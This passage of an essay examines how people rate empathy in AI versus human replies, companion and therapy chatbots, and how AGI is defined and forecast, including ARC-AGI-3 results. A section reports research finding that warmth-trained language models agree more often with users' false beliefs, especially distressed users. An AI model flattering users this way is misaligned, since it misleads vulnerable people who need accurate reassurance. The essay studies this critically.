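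Wenger and colleagues call this combination the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people is consistent but modest, since someone choosing at random would pick the human deck half the time. About a quarter of participants in the first and last experiments chose AI most of the time. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to read, so they rated each source when they were most willing to hear from it.

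Preferring a human reply to a better-worded AI reply is less paradoxical if people want something besides wording, just as a child's drawing can matter more to her mother than a better one by a stranger. Rubin and colleagues found that many people would rather wait for a human reply than get an AI reply immediately. Some even chose to wait just for a person to read what they had written, without replying, so better wording can't explain their choice.

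### Whether people value a real other mind

The label effect fits the view that people want empathy to come from someone who has feelings and cares about them. The text is the same, so readers must be responding to what they believe about its author. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, those beliefs mattered most for shared feeling and concern, as this view would predict.

But the preference for human empathy may be part of a wider distrust of AI. In the study by Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability (d = 0.28) as much as ratings of its empathy. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which people who knew the true sources of therapy transcripts rated the human ones higher not only for empathy but also for professionalism and factual correctness, which doesn't depend on having feelings. Wenger and colleagues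 also point out that people are reluctant to take AI advice about social issues and moral dilemmas.

General distrust is probably only part of the explanation, because it doesn't easily explain why the label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding, or why some people wanted a human reader who wouldn't reply. The experiments give moderate support to the claim that many people value having another person on the other end, but they don't show why. It could be because a person has felt experience, because of the effort that Perry emphasises, or because a person could have chosen to do something else.

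Wenger and colleagues found that replies seemed more empathic when people thought more effort had gone into them, and that this connection was stronger for human replies, at least in the two larger experiments that tested it, which agrees with Perry. Surprisingly, though, participants in all four experiments thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same thing, or they may not have considered that writing takes a chatbot almost no effort. If recipients judge effort from the text, a chatbot can seem to have made the effort that Perry thinks only a person can make.

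An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same text and varying only the description of its human author. Some participants would be told that she chose each word for them, and others that she picked a standard reply from a list or felt nothing as she wrote. If the latter descriptions lowered ratings as much as an AI label does, what the author did or felt would matter more than whether she was human.

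Even a clear result would show only what people value, not whether they are right about what AI systems lack, because the label changes only what they believe about the author.

### Loneliness and companionship

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly, and that the loneliest benefited most. Over a week of use, people felt this relief each day but didn't start the next day any less lonely. In their paper, De Freitas and his colleagues report that the chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos.

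The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein argues in the same discussion that relief which disappears by morning suggests an addictive technology, especially when the company providing it wants people to come back. His worry is reasonable, but short-lived relief isn't enough to establish addiction, since eating also relieves hunger only for a while. The important question is whether people come to rely on the chatbot and stop seeing their friends.

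Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) studied 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

Another study randomly assigned people vulnerable to loneliness to talk to either a chatbot or a human peer. Both improved mood compared with a control group, but the human peer reduced loneliness more, according to Metko on the blog BrainPost. In the week after the study, people with a human partner were more than twice as likely to keep talking to them as people with a chatbot. This counts against the idea that people will generally find it harder to stop talking to chatbots than to other people.

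Experiments published in *Psychology & Marketing* suggest that a warmer chatbot might reduce people's interest in others, Inc. Russia reports. Shafali Gupta and colleagues showed 167 students conversations in which a chatbot was either emotionally perceptive or dry and mechanical. After seeing the perceptive version, students rated their psychological wellbeing higher but expressed less desire to keep up relationships with people. Both effects were stronger among students who felt closer to the chatbot. In a second experiment, with 350 students, both effects were stronger when augmented reality showed the chatbot as an avatar in the room.

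These students reacted to sample conversations, so the experiments measured their intentions, not changes in their friendships. Someone who has just read a pleasant conversation may feel less need for company for an hour and still go out that evening. To find out whether chatbots replace friends, researchers would have to assign people to use a chatbot for months and count how often they see other people.

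### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials of therapy chatbots measure changes over weeks and include a comparison group. In 2017, Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 students either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group. So people can evidently benefit from a chatbot that is not a language model and has only limited ability to respond to what they say.

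Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model that was trained further on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell substantially more in the Therabot group, with effect sizes of about 0.85 after four weeks and 0.90 after eight. Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in.

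The trial is good evidence that Therabot helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from perceived empathy. Therabot also taught therapeutic techniques, and it gave users attention and a reason to expect improvement, which people on a waiting list don't get. Comparing Therabot with a version that taught the same techniques in neutral language would show how much the warmth added. Because the control group was a waiting list, the trial also can't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist.

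### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly, then asked them questions with known answers, including medical ones. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user seemed sad. Models trained in a similar way to be cold did not show the same drop in accuracy, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors.

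Chatbots that have learned to be warm by agreeing are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them for emotional support, because people who need comfort are often the most likely to have frightening false beliefs. For example, a woman whose father has died may write that he would still be alive if she had rung him that evening. Telling her that she couldn't have known is usually both kind and true, but such a chatbot might tell her that her guilt makes sense.

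Developers train models partly on human ratings, which may encourage replies that confirm what people already believe. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* describes a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a person's belief to an accurate one. Ratings of perceived empathy could favor such answers too.

Warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict, because a good nurse manages both. Ibrahim and colleagues tested particular ways of making models warmer, and developers might keep warm models accurate by also rewarding accuracy when users are upset. Blind ratings of comforting messages wouldn't show whether this worked unless researchers also checked whether the messages were true.

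### AI help for human helpers

Some researchers would rather use AI to improve what people say to each other. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which participants replied to people seeking emotional support, some of them with suggestions from an AI system. Those who received suggestions expressed more empathy than before, especially if they had found it difficult at first. The researchers saw no sign that participants relied on the tool too much.

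When a person writes a reply with AI's help, the recipient still hears from someone who took the time to write to her, but she may value the reply less if she discovers the help. Reis and colleagues found that a doctor who used AI seemed no more empathic than AI alone, and participants in Rubin's studies rated replies lower when they merely suspected that AI had helped.

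## What this means for claims that human-level AI is near

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived or be imminent, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago, and others think it is decades away. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about what AGI means. The argument that we do not know enough about how humans think is stronger against claims that use some definitions of AGI than others.

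### Matching people at tasks or having a mind like ours

Most definitions of human-level AI describe what a system can do. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of sceptical arguments from about 2019, uses the term for machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The list leaves out arguments, such as Searle's and Block's, that a machine might perform as well as a person without being truly conscious or intelligent. The reason, which comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that such machines would transform society either way.

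Definitions based on tasks still differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, ranging from doing most human jobs as well as a typical person to matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google requires only generality. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because even the first large language models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Two people can therefore agree about what AI systems can do and still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

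The argument that we do not know enough about how humans think only slightly weakens the claim that AI will soon match people at tasks. Developers have built systems that reached human performance at chess and speech recognition without copying how people do either, so anyone who thinks the remaining tasks are different has to explain why.

The argument is stronger against the claim that AI will soon have a mind like ours. If "like ours" means that a machine reaches its answers by the same steps as a person, researchers can't check this for most everyday thinking, because they don't know what steps people use. If it means that a machine has feelings like ours, researchers have no reliable way to detect them. So nobody can justify claiming that such a mind will arrive in 2028, or ruling it out.

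Some definitions fall between these two, because they list human mental abilities and require AI to match people at each. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted components and tests AI systems on versions of the tests psychologists give people. In October 2025, it reported that the systems of the time could solve only about half of these tests, many of which are simple.

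In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scheme. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people each system outperforms on each of ten faculties. One of these is social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. The scheme measures what a system accomplishes, not how, so a system could score highly on social cognition without feeling anything.

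These schemes need a list of human abilities but not an explanation of how the brain produces them, much as an optician can test someone's eyesight without a theory of vision. Burnell and colleagues say that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled, and offer their list as a starting point. If the list leaves something out, a system could pass every test and still fail at real work. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing systems on the jobs they will do.

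*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is a poor standard for general intelligence because it isn't general in any meaningful sense. It adds that definitions based on learning have a clear measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That measure doesn't depend on whether the system resembles a person.

### Forecasts and the reasons for them

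Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) takes this to mean 2028 or 2029. He had said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026). He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

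Hassabis has grown more confident partly because of progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In an April interview, he said AI systems still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember better, reason more soundly and perform more consistently. These are problems with how AI systems learn and how reliable they are, and he doesn't think anyone will have to explain human thought before solving them. His predicted dates deserve some caution because they have moved by years within months, and he has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

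The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such optimism, does not expect AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) relies on Hassabis's January 2026 definition of AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" show. Hassabis included inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and controlling a body as well as an elite athlete does. He thought existing systems were nowhere near this. Marcus accepts this definition and thinks Hassabis was right in January.

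Marcus's older objections, which AI Impacts summarises, are that neural networks need too much data, struggle to learn abstract rules, and lack knowledge that people are born with. They rely on claims about how human thought works. If Marcus is right, the problem is that developers have ignored some of what we know about the mind, not that we know nothing about it.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026. In talks, he has compared their training data with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, she has received roughly 10^14 bytes through her eyes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large model. LeCun argues that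 text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and that AI systems should learn, largely from video, to predict how the world changes.

LeCun has co-founded a company to build such systems, so he doesn't think people must fully understand the mind before building them. His argument is stronger against models trained only on text than against models that also train on images and video, or that use tools and learn from trial and error.

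The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used an unusually exact definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks.

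The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. The expert dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so someone who held both median views would give it only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

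The Institute's summary doesn't give the experts' reasons, so it doesn't show that they consider our ignorance of the mind decisive. The definition must explain part of the gap between 2050 and Hassabis's 2028, because a system that beat top professionals in every office job except one would not meet it. The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress, at least in programming. They expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

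AI Impacts lists eleven kinds of argument against reaching human-level AI with existing methods, and none of them is that builders must first explain how people think. The closest comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who suspects that human-level AI will take hundreds of years. He points out that chemistry took millennia and that physicists needed 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted. These examples show how long hard problems can take, but they do little to identify which problems are that hard.

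### The record on ARC-AGI-3

If progress required a better account of human thought, AI systems should have improved slowly at learning unfamiliar things, since no such account has appeared. One way to check this is ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation made up of turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them.

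When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two newer models did no better. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

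ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Nobody has credited these gains to a new theory of human thought. Psychology did help with the test, whose games assume only "core knowledge", such as basic notions about objects. Research on people therefore gave developers a better way to measure progress but did not show them how to achieve it.

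Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. With that harness, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than reasoning for longer did.

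People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the 99.9% may be a fairer comparison with humans, but the 62.7% is the right figure to compare with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. OpenAI had already said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

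ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This result matters a good deal because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. However, the move count measures only the experience Astra needed inside the game, not the enormous amount of text it had already learned from.

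ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't require a system to console, persuade or understand anyone. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, in which case the rise in scores partly reflects practice.

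Scores have since risen further. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three from November 2026: 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't specify the harness, and it shows 99.95% for GPT-6, so we shouldn't compare these figures with 62.7%. Many smaller models still score very low. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, got 89% on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses static puzzles, but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

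A perfect score also doesn't make a system better at ordinary work. In *AI #197*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but the gap between test scores and useful work also matters for OpenAI's claim about AGI, because the company defines AGI by economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

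The record shows that AI can make fast progress at learning unfamiliar tasks without our first understanding human thought better. It doesn't show that the same methods will work for every task, and it provides no evidence about whether Astra's mind is like ours.

### Whether AI could outperform a top counsellor

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation, including counselling. To meet it, AI would have to outperform a counsellor who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues. Whether that would require empathy depends on what counts as performing well.

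Suppose the woman whose father has died sees a counsellor every week. The counsellor assesses her, listens, plans the sessions, watches for signs of danger, keeps records and refers her to a doctor if necessary. To meet the definition, AI has to do better on 90% of the tasks. If we divide the job into twenty tasks and "comfort the client" is one of them, AI could fail at comforting and still qualify. But if most of the other tasks depend on the client's trust, and she doesn't trust a counsellor who can't comfort her, AI would do worse on those tasks too.

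The most natural way to judge a counsellor is by how her clients fare. Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel estimated in 2013 that differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes. If therapists' effects follow a bell curve, clients of a 90th-percentile therapist do better than clients of an average one by a Cohen's d of about 0.29 (1.28 × √0.05). A randomly chosen client of the better therapist would do better than a randomly chosen client of the average one about 58% of the time.

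This standard is easier to meet than "better than nine in ten professionals" sounds, but such a small gap is hard to measure. Trials that compare therapy chatbots with waiting lists can't show whether AI meets the standard. Researchers would have to assign clients at random to AI or to experienced counsellors and follow them for months, counting those who drop out.

The definition doesn't require the AI to feel anything, so affective empathy matters only if it improves results. In 2018, Robert Elliott and colleagues combined 82 samples of therapy clients and found that clients with more empathic therapists tended to do better. The correlation was 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately therapists read their clients.

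This may suggest that a counsellor needs perceived empathy more than either of the other kinds, although clients who are already recovering may rate their therapists more kindly, and tests of accuracy may miss the kind of understanding that helps. People also tend to rate the same words as less empathic when they believe a machine wrote them, so an AI counsellor that disclosed it was an AI might lose some of the benefit of perceived empathy. It could make up for this in other ways, such as being available at three in the morning.

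Cognitive empathy is harder to do without. In the sixth week, the woman might seem calmer and mention in passing that she has found a new home for her father's dog, which she adores. She may be coping better, or she may be planning to kill herself. A counsellor has to notice that the remark could mean either, and ask. A system that missed such things would still help many clients with standard advice, but it would fail at assessing risk, one of the most important parts of the job.

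Montemayor and colleagues would answer that a counsellor notices such a remark because she feels uneasy, and that a machine without feelings would overlook it. If they are right, AI systems should miss more warning signs than good counsellors do, which researchers can test. If AI systems miss fewer, people may still rely on affective empathy to notice these signs, but it isn't necessary for noticing them.

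So the definition requires good outcomes, which probably depend on cognitive empathy in difficult cases but may never depend on affective empathy. An AI system could meet the definition even if the woman still wished that somebody had cared about her father's death. She might recover faster than she would have with a person's help and still reasonably feel that she had missed something. Perry's point about what empathy takes from the giver would still apply, but it wouldn't make the claim of human-level performance false.

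### What a sceptic can still argue

A sceptic who gives up the argument that we know too little about human thinking still has good reasons to doubt the early dates. One is that current systems don't keep learning from their work as people do. Astra can work out a new game within a session, but this doesn't normally change the model itself. A counsellor who has seen five hundred bereaved clients has learned things that help with the next one. Longer notes and regular retraining may prove to be good substitutes, but Hassabis himself counts continuous learning among the unsolved problems.

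Reliability is another. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. Systems that check their own work can do much better. But even the 80% success rate in the panel's forecasts for software tasks would be unacceptable in a counsellor assessing suicide risk.

The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, but should learn better than we do from much less reading. This point matters most for definitions of human-level AI that, like ARC Prize's, require a system to learn as efficiently as a person. For definitions based on tasks, it matters only where examples are scarce, as they may be for rare disorders or for the private conversations in which counsellors do most of their work.

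Creativity is harder to judge. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, finds that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Hassabis had already argued in January that solving a conjecture is much easier than thinking of an important new one. His Einstein Test could provide better evidence than either side has now, if its designers could keep every trace of later physics out of the training data.

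Sceptics can also point to the field's record. Chalmers wrote that people who pioneer a method in AI have repeatedly been too optimistic about it. But recent forecasts have also underestimated progress, including ARC Prize's expectation about efficiency, so the record is a better reason to be very uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive than to expect it late.

Our limited understanding of people still gives sceptics one argument, about measurement. Developers made fast progress on ARC-AGI-3 once they had a clear score to improve. But Burnell and colleagues say the available tests of social cognition have large gaps. The results of counselling may also take months to appear, and they depend on much besides the counsellor. A sceptic can therefore predict that AI will match the best mathematicians and programmers years before it matches the best counsellors. That prediction would fail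 if models trained mainly on mathematics and code also did better than experienced counsellors in long trials with real clients.
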